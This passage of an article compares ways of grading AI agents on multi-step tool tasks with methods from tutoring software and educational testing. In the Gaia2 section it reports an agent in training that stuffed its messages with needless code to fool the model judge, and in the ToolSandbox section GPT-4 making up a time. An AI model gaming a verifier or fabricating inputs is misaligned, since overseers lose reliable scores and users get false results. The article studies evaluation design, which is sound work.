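| GPT-5, measured | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, measured | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

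Both models are more consistent than you would expect from their success rates alone. GPT-5 passed 58% of the tasks every time, never passed 8%, and passed the remaining third or so only some of the time. The tasks it never passed may be too hard for it, but some may have faulty answer keys, since Cuadron and colleagues estimated a 92% ceiling for the retail tasks.

Errors in the check affect pass@*k* and pass^*k* differently. If an agent cannot solve a task, but each of its wrong attempts has a 5% chance of passing the tests, its pass@10 would be about 40%. False rejections lower pass^*k* more than pass@*k*, because a single one makes a series of successes count as a failure.

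### How little one pass or fail reveals

A pass-or-fail grade carries an average of one bit of information when both results are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 5%, the average is about 0.29 bits, no matter how many hours the agent worked. Scores from small benchmarks are therefore imprecise. If an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and passes 60% of them, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

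Long tasks make this worse. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 0.6% of such tasks, and one with 90% accuracy per step would finish about 0.003%. Both would most likely score zero on a benchmark of 50 tasks, although the second makes mistakes twice as often. The score also wouldn't show whether a run failed at the second step or the ninety-ninth.

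The same shortage of information affects training. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares the scores of a model's several attempts at each task. If the scores are all equal, the model learns nothing from that task. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the original SWE-Gym tasks, this happened in 1,475 of 3,840 groups of eight attempts.

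## References that accept several paths

Requiring an exact match with one reference path is too strict for Run B, and comparing final databases does not detect that Run C skipped the identity check. A reference that described what acceptable solutions have in common would reduce both problems. Developers of intelligent tutoring systems, programs that guide a student through a problem step by step, have worked on this since the 1980s. These systems mark each step as the student works, so if the reference is too narrow, they immediately mark correct work as wrong. Even school problems can have many correct solutions. Waalkens, Aleven and Taatgen (2013), in *Does supporting multiple student strategies lead to greater learning and motivation?*, count 64 minor variations of one simple procedure for solving proportions, and mention very simple computer programs with thousands.

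### Rules, constraints and graphs

A model-tracing tutor contains rules that can solve the problem, and it checks whether the student's step is one that the rules allow. *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* (Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin, 2003) gives the example of a triangle with two equal sides, in which angle A is 65° and the student has to find angle C. One rule sets angle B to 65° because angles opposite equal sides are equal. Another subtracts A and B from 180°, which leaves 50° for C. Because the software can combine rules in different ways, a modest set of rules covers many paths that nobody has written out.

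Model-tracing tutors also contain "buggy" rules, which reproduce common mistakes. For example, students often assume that the two angles at the bottom of the drawing are equal. A buggy rule with the same assumption gives 65° for C, so when a student enters 65°, the tutor can explain that mistake.

Collecting such mistakes takes a lot of work, and a collection made with one group of students may not fit the next. Ohlsson (2015), in *Constraint-Based Modeling*, recounts how he designed constraint-based tutors to avoid the need for it. A constraint has a relevance condition, which determines when it applies, and a satisfaction condition, which must then be true. In his example, anyone who is driving in New Zealand had better be on the left side of the road. The tutor tests every constraint against the current state of the student's work, *s*:

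*s* violates a constraint if relevance(*s*) is true and satisfaction(*s*) is false.

The tutor accepts the work if it violates no constraint. In the triangle problem, one constraint is that if the student gives another angle the same size as a known base angle, that other angle must also be a base angle. An answer of 65° for C violates this constraint. The tutor ignores how the student reached the current state, so a student can switch strategies halfway without penalty.

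Example-tracing tutors compare a student's steps with recorded solutions, so they need neither rules nor constraints. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes tools for building them. An author solves a problem in the tutor's interface, in as many ways as the tutor should accept. The software records the solutions as a behaviour graph, where each link is a step and each path from start to finish is an acceptable solution. The author can then generalise the graph, for example by allowing certain steps in any order. Aleven and colleagues estimate that this makes tutors four to eight times cheaper to develop, partly because the author doesn't have to be a programmer.

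One of their graphs covers a chemistry problem in which the student multiplies by three conversion factors to get from 1.216 kg of methanol to 18.98 moles of oxygen. Teachers prefer an order in which the units cancel at each step, but the result is the same in any order. The graph therefore also includes another order and labels the teachers' order as preferred, which affects the hints but not the grading.

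At one point in this problem, an entry of "1 mol" fits both routes. The tutor keeps both open until the student names a substance, then drops the route that no longer fits. If it picked one route at the first ambiguous entry, it could reject a correct continuation along the other. Greedy pairing of tool calls causes false rejections for the same reason.

### What happens when nothing matches

These tutors differ most in how they treat work that their developers did not foresee. A model-tracing tutor marks a step wrong if no rule produces it, so it can reject a correct step when the developer left out a rule. An example-tracing tutor does the same with a step missing from its graph. A constraint-based tutor accepts any state that violates no constraint, so it can accept wrong work when the developer left out a constraint. Mitrovic and colleagues call these defaults "guilty until proven innocent"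 and "innocent until proven guilty".

Gaps in a set of constraints are hard to avoid. *Implementing CBM* (Mitrovic and Ohlsson, 2015) reports that SQL-Tutor, the first constraint-based tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, had 400 constraints in its first evaluation in 1998 and more than 700 by 2015. Ohlsson lists how a developer can tell when a set of constraints is complete as an open question.

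In the flight example, a single constraint would express the airline's firm rule that the agent must verify the customer before opening or changing a booking. Runs A, B and D satisfy it and Run C violates it, which is how the compliance officer sorted them. A grader can check the constraint without a list of acceptable paths, but it needs a state that includes whether and when the agent verified the customer, and the airline's final database doesn't record that.

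### A dispute about how much the state reveals

Tutoring software researchers argued about the same difficulty in the 2000s. Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, in *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms* (2005), built both kinds of tutor for statistical hypothesis testing. The final answer to a problem in this subject is only whether to reject a hypothesis, which gives a tutor almost nothing to diagnose. They therefore redefined the state to include intermediate values, such as the test statistic, and required students to enter them. They also wrote constraints about order, including one that stops students from generating a sample before stating their hypotheses.

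In their view, these changes brought the solution process back into a method that was supposed to ignore it. They concluded that pure constraint-based tutoring is feasible only where the solution itself contains a lot of information, as an algebraic expression or a database query does. Model tracing works whether or not the solution contains much information, and they judged its feedback better, especially for problems with many nested subgoals. The feedback could tell a student which step to take next or explain a mistake in the overall procedure.

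The model-tracing tutor also took more work to build. Its 76 rules took about four months, including time spent learning the software for writing rules, while the constraint-based tutor's 43 constraints took about 18 working days. Without the learning time, writing a constraint took about as long as writing its corresponding rules, and only the rules for planning a solution were extra. Mitrovic and colleagues, who came from both camps, found a similar trade-off when they rebuilt part of a constraint-based tutor for database design with model tracing. The 25 rules let the tutor give hints about planning, while the 23 constraints they replaced covered more of the subject. They reached a milder conclusion, that either kind of tutor can acquire most of the other's features if its developers put in the extra work.

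Kodaganallur and colleagues also tried two tutors that were already in use. SQL-Tutor accepted two wrong queries and rejected a correct one, while Ms. Lindquist, a model-tracing algebra tutor, gave only correct feedback. This is weak evidence for model tracing because, as they acknowledge, they tried the tutors briefly and algebra may be easier to mark than database queries. But the rejected query shows that an "innocent until proven guilty" default does not rule out false rejections. SQL-Tutor stores one ideal solution to each problem and relies on its constraints to recognise every equivalent way of writing it, so it can reject a correct query written in a way that a constraint's author didn't anticipate.

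A constraint for adding fractions, which they quote from earlier work by Ohlsson and a colleague, has a flaw of this kind. It applies when a student gives (*x* + *y*)/*d* as the sum of *x*/*d*₁ and *y*/*d*₂, and requires all three denominators to be equal. It is meant to catch students who add the numerators without first finding a common denominator. But in 1/3 + 1/15 = 2/5, the answer's numerator happens to equal 1 + 1 and the three denominators differ, so a tutor that applied the constraint to the final fraction would mark this correct answer wrong.

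Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2006) published *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal*, and Kodaganallur and colleagues replied with *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, which rejected the critique and extended their criticism to the method in general. One point was still unresolved in 2015. Kodaganallur and colleagues had found that they needed "buggy constraints" to give feedback as specific as a model-tracing tutor's, such as telling students that they had used the population formula for standard deviation on a sample. Mitrovic and Ohlsson call this supposed need a misconception, because constraints are supposed to encode correct knowledge. The disagreement matters for teaching but hardly for grading, because a constraint that requires the right value already catches the error, and the buggy constraint only selects a more helpful message.

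The two sides disagree less about process than their exchange suggests. Mitrovic and Ohlsson distinguish state constraints, which concern the work at one moment, from path constraints, which concern a sequence of events. They say that in practice a tutor needs path constraints to catch all student errors. They don't accept that this limits the method to a few subjects, and point to successful tutors for procedural tasks such as database normalisation. They also cite 16 studies that support SQL-Tutor's effectiveness. Those studies are good evidence that students learn from it, but a tutor can teach well and still misjudge some unusual solutions. Neither the 16 studies nor the brief trial of SQL-Tutor gives an error rate on a representative set of student answers.

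When grading an agent, developers should decide what the state will record before writing conditions on it. The airline's developers could make `verify_identity` write a time-stamped entry to the database, or count the log of tool calls as part of the state. Either change would make it possible to fail Run C with a constraint. The assertions in τ²-bench are also conditions on a state, so they can check only what that state records.

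### Whether students benefit from more freedom

A reference that accepts more solutions takes longer to build, and Aleven (2010) notes that building the model already takes up much of the development time of a rule-based tutor. Waalkens and colleagues tested whether the additional work helps students. They built three versions of an example-tracing tutor for linear equations. All three used the same 44 equations and differed only in which solutions they accepted.

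| Version | Solutions accepted | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | The textbook strategy, with every intermediate step written out and terms moved in a fixed order | 18 |
| Flexible standard | The textbook strategy, with intermediate steps optional and terms moved in any order | 16 |
| Multi-strategy | Any reasonable strategy in which each step brings the equation closer to its solution | 23 |

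The textbook strategy first multiplies out any brackets. For 2(*x* + 1) = 4, the steps are 2*x* + 2 = 4, 2*x* = 2 and *x* = 1. The multi-strategy version also let students start by dividing both sides by 2, which is quicker. It still rejected divisions that produced fractions and steps that were mathematically valid but pointless, such as adding 100 to both sides. The graph for its hardest equations had 96 paths, compared with one in the strict version, and was painstaking to build.

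Waalkens and colleagues randomly assigned the versions to students about to enter grade 7 or 8 at two schools near Pittsburgh. The students worked for two hours a day on three days of their summer holidays, and 57 of the 73 provided valid data. They improved at the kinds of equation they had practised, but the three groups did not differ significantly in learning or motivation. Students with the multi-strategy version did not report feeling freer than the others.

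With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But judging by the tutor's logs, a simpler explanation is that students hardly used the freedom they had. Students in the multi-strategy group departed from the textbook strategy on only 4% of the simpler equations with brackets and 9% of the harder ones. Most had probably learned that strategy at school, and it worked for every equation in the set. Smaller variations were common. Where the tutor allowed it, students skipped 17% of the intermediate steps and moved the terms in a different order on 38% of the equations that required several moves.

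The strict version of the tutor marked an average of 6.7 valid steps per student as wrong, compared with 0.75 for the flexible version. Waalkens and colleagues therefore recommend accepting minor variations even for beginners, and think that students meant to learn several strategies will need encouragement to try them. The strict version may have done less harm than this count suggests, because its messages explained that the rejected steps were not mathematically wrong. An agent whose run fails an automatic check usually gets no such explanation, and in training it gets only a lower reward.

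The experiment also suggests that developers should look at real attempts before deciding what a reference must accept. Most of the 96 paths were of little use to these students, and most of the wrongly rejected steps came from a few harmless changes of order. Agents may well vary more than students who have all learned one method.

### Milestones in a dependency graph

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) grades agents against a graph of milestones rather than a graph of complete solutions. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, many of which imitate phone functions, and a language model plays the user. For each scenario, the developers list milestones, which are events or states that every acceptable run should reach. The graph records which milestones must come before others and leaves the rest of the order open.

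In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has called `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

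An agent may first try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because milestones don't measure efficiency and the benchmark reports the number of turns separately. With a single reference path, the failed attempt would have to be part of the path or count as an extra call.

To score a run, the software takes a snapshot of the conversation and the databases at each turn. Every milestone has a function that measures how similar a snapshot is to what the milestone requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then looks for the best way to assign milestones to turns. If there are *n* milestones, *f*(*i*) is the turn assigned to milestone *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the similarity function for that milestone, the milestone score is

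*M*₊ = max over permitted *f* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(*f*(*i*)).

An assignment is permitted if it puts the milestones in an order that the graph allows. The software compares all permitted assignments, so an early action that only partly matches a milestone does not prevent a later action from matching it fully.

Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. The software scores them in the same way to obtain *M*₋, and the final score is

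score = *M*₊ if *M*₋ = 0, and 0 otherwise.

Any match with a minefield reduces the whole score to 0. Most minefields are in scenarios that the agent cannot complete because the developers have withheld a necessary tool. In one of these, the agent has to work out a time difference but has no way to find the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to the tool that calculates differences, so its score was 0.

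Three milestones are enough for the flight example. The table assumes that each one is either fully met or not met at all.

| Milestone | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `verify_identity` succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. `change_flight` has the right arguments, after milestone 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. The booking shows the requested date, after milestone 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
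| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Run B now gets full marks, because neither the order of the lookups nor the extra fare check affects any milestone. An agent that changed the flight before verifying the customer would get 0.67, because no permitted assignment matches both milestones 1 and 2.

The scores for Runs C and D are harder to defend. Run C breaks the airline's only firm rule but scores twice as high as Run D, mainly because milestones 2 and 3 both depend on the date. Adding more milestones about the booking would widen the gap even if the runs stayed the same. Requiring a score of 1 to pass avoids this problem but gives up partial credit. A minefield for any change to a booking while the customer is unverified would reduce Run C's score to 0, if the simulator records who has been verified.

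Minefields also catch unwanted actions that recall misses, such as cancelling another of the customer's bookings, but only if a developer anticipated them. ToolSandbox checks for the required events and treats any other action as harmless unless it is listed as a minefield.

### Free reading and fixed writing

Gaia2 is stricter about unlisted actions, but only if they change something. *ARE* (2025), by Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes both this benchmark and the platform it runs on. Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. The developers label each tool as "read" or "write" according to whether it can modify an app's data. An agent may read anything, in any order and any number of times. Its writes must match a minimal set prepared by an annotator and follow the dependencies between them. Writes that don't depend on each other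 can come in any order.

The verifier (the software that grades the run) compares the arguments of each write with those of the corresponding write in the annotator's set. Depending on the type of argument, it either requires an exact match or uses a language model to check whether the two are equivalent. A message can therefore be worded differently from the annotator's and still pass.

In an example scenario, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back. The user then asks it to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent first looks for her reply in the chat app, but she answers by email, so it finds the password there and forwards it. It doesn't matter how many times the agent looked in the wrong app. The verifier checks the writes at the end of each turn, when the agent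 reports to the user, and ends the run if they don't pass. An agent that got the first request wrong could not correct the mistake during the second.

In the flight example, this method gives the same verdicts as comparing final databases. Unlike that comparison, it also detects an unwanted change that the agent later reversed, because the change and its reversal appear in the log as two extra writes. Comparing writes also suits an environment that changes while the agent works, because the verifier can separate the agent's changes from all others. In Gaia2, for example, friends send messages and scheduled events occur during the task.

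Annotators can also write hints, which give a complete solution in ordinary language, but the verifier doesn't grade agents against them. Reviewers use the hints to check that a scenario works, and developers can give them to an agent during training when a scenario is too hard for it.

Meta's researchers compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs and found an agreement of 0.98. This is much higher than the agreement Im found for the built-in check of τ-bench's successor, though the two studies used different tasks and runs. High agreement on a fixed set of runs does not guarantee that a verifier will remain reliable during training. In early training experiments with this verifier, an agent learned to fill the text in its write actions with needlessly complicated code, which caused the model judge to accept those actions incorrectly. The researchers then added a check on whether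 the text was sensible. The agent had exploited the part of the verifier that is deliberately flexible. An exact comparison would have rejected this text, but it would also have rejected most honest messages because of their wording.

### What the reference still fixes

Each of these methods lets some parts of a solution vary but fixes others. In ToolSandbox's text-message scenario, an agent that found the phone number in an old message instead of the contact list would send the right text to the right person, but it would miss the `search_contacts` milestone and score at most 0.75. In Gaia2's password scenario, the user never said how to contact their mother. If the annotator's set contains a chat message, an agent that emails her fails because it made a different write.

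Similarly, in the flight example, suppose the airline allows free cancellation, and an agent moves the customer by cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. The customer gets the right flight at the same price. But the agent never calls `change_flight`, so it misses that milestone, makes the wrong set of writes and leaves a database that differs from the expected one. Whether it should pass is debatable, since the customer also has a new booking number. The three references can't be used to decide this, because they were written with only one way of changing the booking in mind.

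A behaviour graph could include both ways, because its branches represent alternatives and a student needs to complete only one. In ToolSandbox's milestone graphs, branches leave only the order of the milestones open. The agent still has to reach every milestone, because ToolSandbox averages over all of them. To accept a different method, a developer has to add an alternative set of milestones or define the existing ones more loosely. Lu and colleagues check the milestones by having a second person attempt each scenario as the agent, which can reveal an unnecessary requirement if that person solves the task differently. Developers can also merge several successful runs into one reference, although some of those runs may have reached the right result by a bad route.

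Defining milestones as states, without naming the tools that must produce them, removes some of these false rejections. The text-message scenario would lose little without the `search_contacts` milestone, because milestone 4 already requires exactly the right number. The flight task should keep `verify_identity`, because the airline's policy requires it in every run and no later state depends on it. A developer can test each proposed milestone by asking whether every acceptable run needs it. The flight search fails that test if the customer already knows which flight they want, but the identity check passes.

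## Partial credit and process data in educational testing

The milestone scores in the flight example depended on how the developer happened to divide the task. Examiners have the same problem when they give partial credit, and they use statistical models to estimate, from many people's results, what each mark indicates about ability. Since about 2012, large international tests have also collected process data, the time-stamped logs of what each test-taker did, so examiners can give marks for the steps too.

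### Buying the cheapest ticket

PISA (the Programme for International Student Assessment) is a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD. Its 2012 round included problems that students solved on a simulated device. In one, the student has to buy the cheapest ticket for four subway trips in one day from an unfamiliar machine. The student chooses a network, a fare and a type of ticket, and can cancel and start again before pressing "buy". At the student fare, four single trips cost 8 zeds (an invented currency) and a day ticket costs 9.

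For full credit, the student must look at both prices and then buy the cheaper ticket. A student who buys either ticket without comparing the prices gets partial credit. The table applies these rules to four imaginary students.

| Student | Prices seen before buying | Ticket bought | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day ticket and four single trips | Four single trips, 8 zeds | 2 (full) |
| 2 | Four single trips only | Four single trips, 8 zeds | 1 (partial) |
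| 3 | Day ticket only | Day ticket, 9 zeds | 1 (partial) |
| 4 | Country trains at full fare | Four single trips on the wrong network, 72 zeds | 0 |

Full credit therefore required comparing the prices as well as buying the right ticket. An outcome check would pass both Student 1 and Student 2, who bought the same ticket. Student 2, like Run C, reached the right result but skipped a check. The argument for withholding the second mark is that Student 2 was partly lucky, since someone who has seen only one price can't know whether it is the lower one. The rule is still much looser than a path score, because students can look at the two tickets in either order and lose no marks for exploring irrelevant options first.

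Qiao and Jiao (2018), in *Data Mining Techniques in Analyzing Process Data*, applied the rule by hand to the logs of 426 American students. They gave full credit to 121 (28.4%), partial credit to 224 (52.6%) and none to 81 (19.0%). Some students in the partial-credit group had bought the cheapest ticket, so grading only the ticket would have given a success rate above 28.4%.

Other PISA tasks used the log differently, either to lower the mark of a student who succeeded or to raise the mark of one who failed. One asked students to put a music player into a given state in as few clicks as possible. Students who did it in 13 clicks or fewer got full credit, and those who took more got partial credit. In another, students had to work out which controls on an air conditioner affected temperature and which affected humidity, then draw the connections. A student who drew them wrongly still got partial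 credit for changing one control at a time.

### Masters's partial credit model

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put students in order, but they don't show how much more ability a 2 requires than a 1. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, introduced a model that estimates this from data. It extends the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. If an item has a maximum score of *m*, a person has ability *θ*, and the item has parameters *δ*₁ to *δ*ₘ, then

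P(score = *x*) = exp[Σⱼ₌₁ˣ (*θ* − *δ*ⱼ)] / Σₖ₌₀ᵐ exp[Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (*θ* − *δ*ⱼ)],

where a sum with no terms counts as 0. The formula follows from a simpler statement about neighbouring scores. Among people of ability *θ* who score either *x* − 1 or *x*, the share who score *x* is exp(*θ* − *δ*ₓ)/[1 + exp(*θ* − *δ*ₓ)]. So *δ*ₓ is the ability at which the two scores are equally likely.

Take a three-category item such as the ticket task, with *δ*₁ = −1 and *δ*₂ = 0.6. For a student of ability 0, the numerators for scores 0, 1 and 2 are

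- exp(0) = 1
- exp(0 + 1) = 2.72
- exp(1 + 0 − 0.6) = exp(0.4) = 1.49

They add up to 5.21, and dividing each by this total gives the middle row of the table.

| Ability | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

These values of *δ* are chosen so that the middle row comes close to the shares in the American sample. A real analysis would estimate them from many students' scores on several tasks, because scores on one task can't separate the students' ability from the task's difficulty.

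It is tempting to read *δ*₂ as the difficulty of the second step, and Masters motivated the model with a person who works through an item step by step. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show why this reading is wrong. Their example is an arithmetic problem whose first two steps are to add 1/2 and 0.25 and to divide the result by 0.03. In one version the third step is to take a square root. In another it is an integral that hardly any 15-year-old could solve. For students of one particular ability, they suppose these probabilities:

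| Third step | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Integral | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44999 | 0.00001 |

The second step is equally hard in both versions, since half of the students who complete the first step also complete the second. But *δ*₂ depends only on the ratio of students scoring 1 to students scoring 2. That ratio is three to one in the square-root version and almost exactly one to one in the integral version, so the harder third step lowers *δ*₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1, and makes the second step look easier. Verhelst and Verstralen recommend a sequential model for work done in steps, which estimates the chance of completing each step among students who completed the one before. For the second step, that chance is one half in both versions.

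They also give a better justification for the partial credit model. The model fits the total of several right-or-wrong marks even when those marks depend on one another, as long as totals from different groups of marks are independent among people of equal ability. The milestone scores in the flight example are totals of this kind.

### When the scores are not in one order

Masters's model applies to scores whose categories are ordered along a single scale of ability. This ordering is doubtful when two strategies pass through different intermediate states. For example, a marking scheme for the equation 2(*x* + 1) = 4 from the tutoring experiment might follow the textbook strategy, with one mark for 2*x* + 2 = 4, a second for 2*x* = 2 and a third for *x* = 1. A student who multiplies out the brackets and then gives up gets one mark with two steps still to go. Another student, who divides both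 sides by 2 and reaches *x* + 1 = 2, one step from the end, but then writes *x* = 3, gets no marks.

Estimating the *δ* parameters can't fix the scheme, because the scores no longer show that the second student got further. The examiner could add *x* + 1 = 2 as an alternative milestone, but would have to decide whether it is worth two marks, based on the steps left, or one, based on the steps taken.

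Differences in strategy complicate measurement even when every item is scored right or wrong, because an item that is hard by one method may be easy by another. *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1987) treats each person's strategy as one of *K* hidden classes. The examiner sees only the answers, and the standard models of ability apply within each class. The examiner also needs a theory that uses an item's features to predict how hard it will be under each strategy.

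One example is a test of mental rotation. The person sees a drawing of an object and decides whether a second drawing could show the same object rotated. They can rotate the object in their mind, which gets harder as the angle grows, or compare features one by one, which gets harder as the number of features grows. The example uses three invented items that get progressively harder for people who rotate and easier for people who compare features.

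| Item | Angle | Features to match | Difficulty for rotators | Difficulty for feature-comparers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose that three quarters of people rotate and one quarter compare features, and that ability has a standard normal distribution in both groups. One person gets item 1 wrong and the other two right. Under each strategy *k*, the average probability of this pattern is

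*L*ₖ = ∫ P(pattern | *θ*, *k*) *g*ₖ(*θ*) d*θ*,

where *g*ₖ is the distribution of ability in the class. The probability that the person used strategy *k* is then, by Bayes's theorem,

*π*ₖ*L*ₖ / Σⱼ *π*ⱼ*L*ⱼ,

where *π*ₖ is the share of people who use that strategy. The pattern is nearly eight times as probable for a feature-comparer, which outweighs the three-to-one odds the other way. The result is 0.72 for comparing features and 0.28 for rotating. The person's estimated ability is 0.50 under the first strategy and 0.32 under the second, so the same answers support two different estimates.

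Mislevy and Verhelst's model relies on the strong assumptions that each person uses one strategy for the whole test and that the examiner knows in advance what the strategies are. If every item were equally hard under both strategies, the examiner could not tell from the answers which one a person had used. Mislevy and Verhelst wrote for tests that record only answers, but a log of the person's actions can sometimes show the strategy directly.

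### What the logs contain

Much of the research on such logs uses PIAAC, the OECD's survey of the skills of adults aged 16 to 65. Its first round included 14 tasks in simulated email programs, web browsers and spreadsheets. In a sample task, the person looks through a list of websites and bookmarks all those that require neither registration nor a fee. The log might read "start, click second link, click 'learn more', bookmark, next, confirm".

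In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers have to prepare raw logs by correcting time stamps, removing duplicate events and merging events that make up one action. These choices can change the results substantially. In their American sample, the median person generated 78 events in a task about replying to a group email, while a five-country study of the same task counted a median of 34 actions. The samples differ, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from what each study counted as one action, which also affects any score based on sequence length.

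### Short sequences and nearest paths

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive actions. If Student 1 looks at the day ticket first, the log contains the two-action sequence "day ticket, cancel", while Student 2's log does not. To find sequences that separate successful from unsuccessful people, researchers count each one and often give it the weight

[1 + log(*f*)] × log(*N*/*s*),

where *f* is how often it occurs, *N* is the number of people and *s* is the number whose logs contain it. A sequence that appears in everybody's log has a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0. A chi-square test then compares the weights for people who completed the task with the weights for those who did not.

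Qiao and Jiao used counts of 32 short sequences, plus four measures of time, to predict the scores they had assigned. The most useful predictor was the four-action sequence "subway, student fare, day ticket, cancel". A student who looks at the day ticket and then wants the cheaper ticket has to cancel. A decision tree that used only five of the 36 measures agreed with the hand-assigned scores for 95% of 106 students whose data were not used to build it. However, Qiao and Jiao had scored the students from the same logs and had chosen the sequences with the scoring rule in mind, so the tree mostly recovered that rule. The tree could replace the hand-scoring, but it adds no evidence that comparing fares is a sign of skill.

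N-grams retain only the order of neighbouring actions. To compare whole sequences, researchers use edit distance or the longest common subsequence, which are also used to grade agents against a reference path. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data From PISA Interactive Problem-Solving* (Han, He and von Davier, 2019) describes earlier work that measured the distance from each person's sequence to several reference sequences to find the strategy the person had most likely used. The smallest of these distances can serve as the score.

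The ticket task shows why several references help. The shortest full-credit path looks at the day ticket first and takes nine actions:

subway, student fare, day ticket, cancel, subway, student fare, single trips, four, buy.

A student who looks at the single trips first has to cancel twice, which brings the total to 14 actions. Turning this sequence into the nine-action path takes five deletions, so its normalised edit distance is 5/14, or 0.36. Student 2, who never compares, takes five actions and has a distance of 4/9, or 0.44. With one reference, the two distances are close, although only the first student earned full credit. If the 14-action path is added as a second reference, the first student's distance falls to 0 and Student 2's stays at 0.44.

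Distance from a good path doesn't measure quality by itself. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *Academic Resilience and Behavioral Patterns in a Digital Problem-Solving Task* that across several PIAAC tasks, people whose sequences were closer to expert solutions tended to be more proficient, but proficient people did not always take the fewest actions. Their own study used another ticket machine question, which told students exactly which ticket to buy. Among students from poor families in four countries, those who were good at mathematics took longer routes and turned back more often than the others. A score based on the shortest path would penalize them for this. But Sun and colleagues classified the students by their mathematics results, so the finding doesn't show that turning back helped anyone buy the ticket.

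### Counting the steps that remain

Wang, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Leveraging Distance-Based Effectiveness Indicators for Enhanced Behavioral Pattern Discovery in Complex Problem-Solving*, use a measure that needs no reference path. For each state *s* of the task, *d*(*s*) is the smallest number of actions that would lead from *s* to any acceptable end state. An action that changes the state from *s* to *s*′ has the value

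Δ = *d*(*s*) − *d*(*s*′),

which is positive if the action brings the goal closer. In the equation example, both students' work could be placed on this one scale, with two steps left for the first and one for the second before the slip.

They tested the measure on a task in which two students try to balance a beam. One student starts with weights of 50, 100, 300 and 500 grams and can pass them to the other. Each student must hang exactly one weight at one of four positions on their own side. Many combinations balance, such as 50 grams at position 2 against 100 grams at position 1, and the students can switch from one to another halfway. The task has 10,000 possible states and 168,000 possible moves between them, too many for an examiner to judge by hand. The shortest solution takes three moves, but the 422 pairs made an average of 49.5. 39.5% of the pairs succeeded.

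The same action can be good or bad in this task, depending on the state. In one state, removing the 100-gram weight from position 1 leaves the pair three moves from a solution instead of two. If the partner has hung 300 grams at position 1, removing the same weight does no harm, because the student can then balance the beam by hanging it at position 3.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of describing each action: by what the student did, by Δ, or by the distances before and after it (for example, "from 2 to 1"). They then looked for actions whose frequency differed significantly between successful and unsuccessful pairs. Of the distinct single actions, 81.3% differed significantly when described by before-and-after distances, 9.7% when described by what the student did, and none when described by Δ alone. For sequences of two actions, the shares were 25.6% with before-and-after distances,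 22.2% with Δ, and zero with what the student did.

Some of this is circular, because one of the most distinctive actions of successful pairs was the move from distance 1 to distance 0, which balances the beam. Other patterns are more informative. Unsuccessful pairs made more moves that left them four steps from a solution, one step further away than where they had started. Successful pairs made more moves that left them one step away, which Wang and colleagues interpret as trial and error by students who had already found a workable approach. A grader that penalised every move with Δ = 0 would treat these two kinds of behaviour alike.

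The result also depends on what counts as part of the state, as it did for constraint-based tutors. Suppose the state of the ticket task is only what the machine displays, and the goal is to buy the cheapest ticket. A student who has chosen the subway and the student fare is three actions from the goal. If the student then looks at the day ticket, the goal is six actions away, because the student must cancel and start again. This gives Δ = −3, so the price comparison that earns full credit looks like a serious mistake. If the state also includes which prices the student has seen, and the goal includes having seen both, the same action takes the student from seven actions away to six, and Δ = 1.

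### Better estimates from the same answers

All of these methods describe behaviour. In *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) ask whether behaviour can also make an ordinary ability score more accurate. They use the test-takers' answers to determine which behaviour is relevant, without deciding which actions are good, and then use that behaviour to reduce the part of the score that comes from luck.

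Software first converts each log into a list of numbers, called features, which must include the person's score on the item. A standard model then estimates ability in two ways: once from the scores on all the items, and once from the score on each item alone. For each item *j*, the method has two steps:

1. Predict the estimate based on item *j* alone from the person's behaviour on all the other items. Call this prediction *T*.
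2. Predict the estimate based on all the items from *T* and the score on item *j*.

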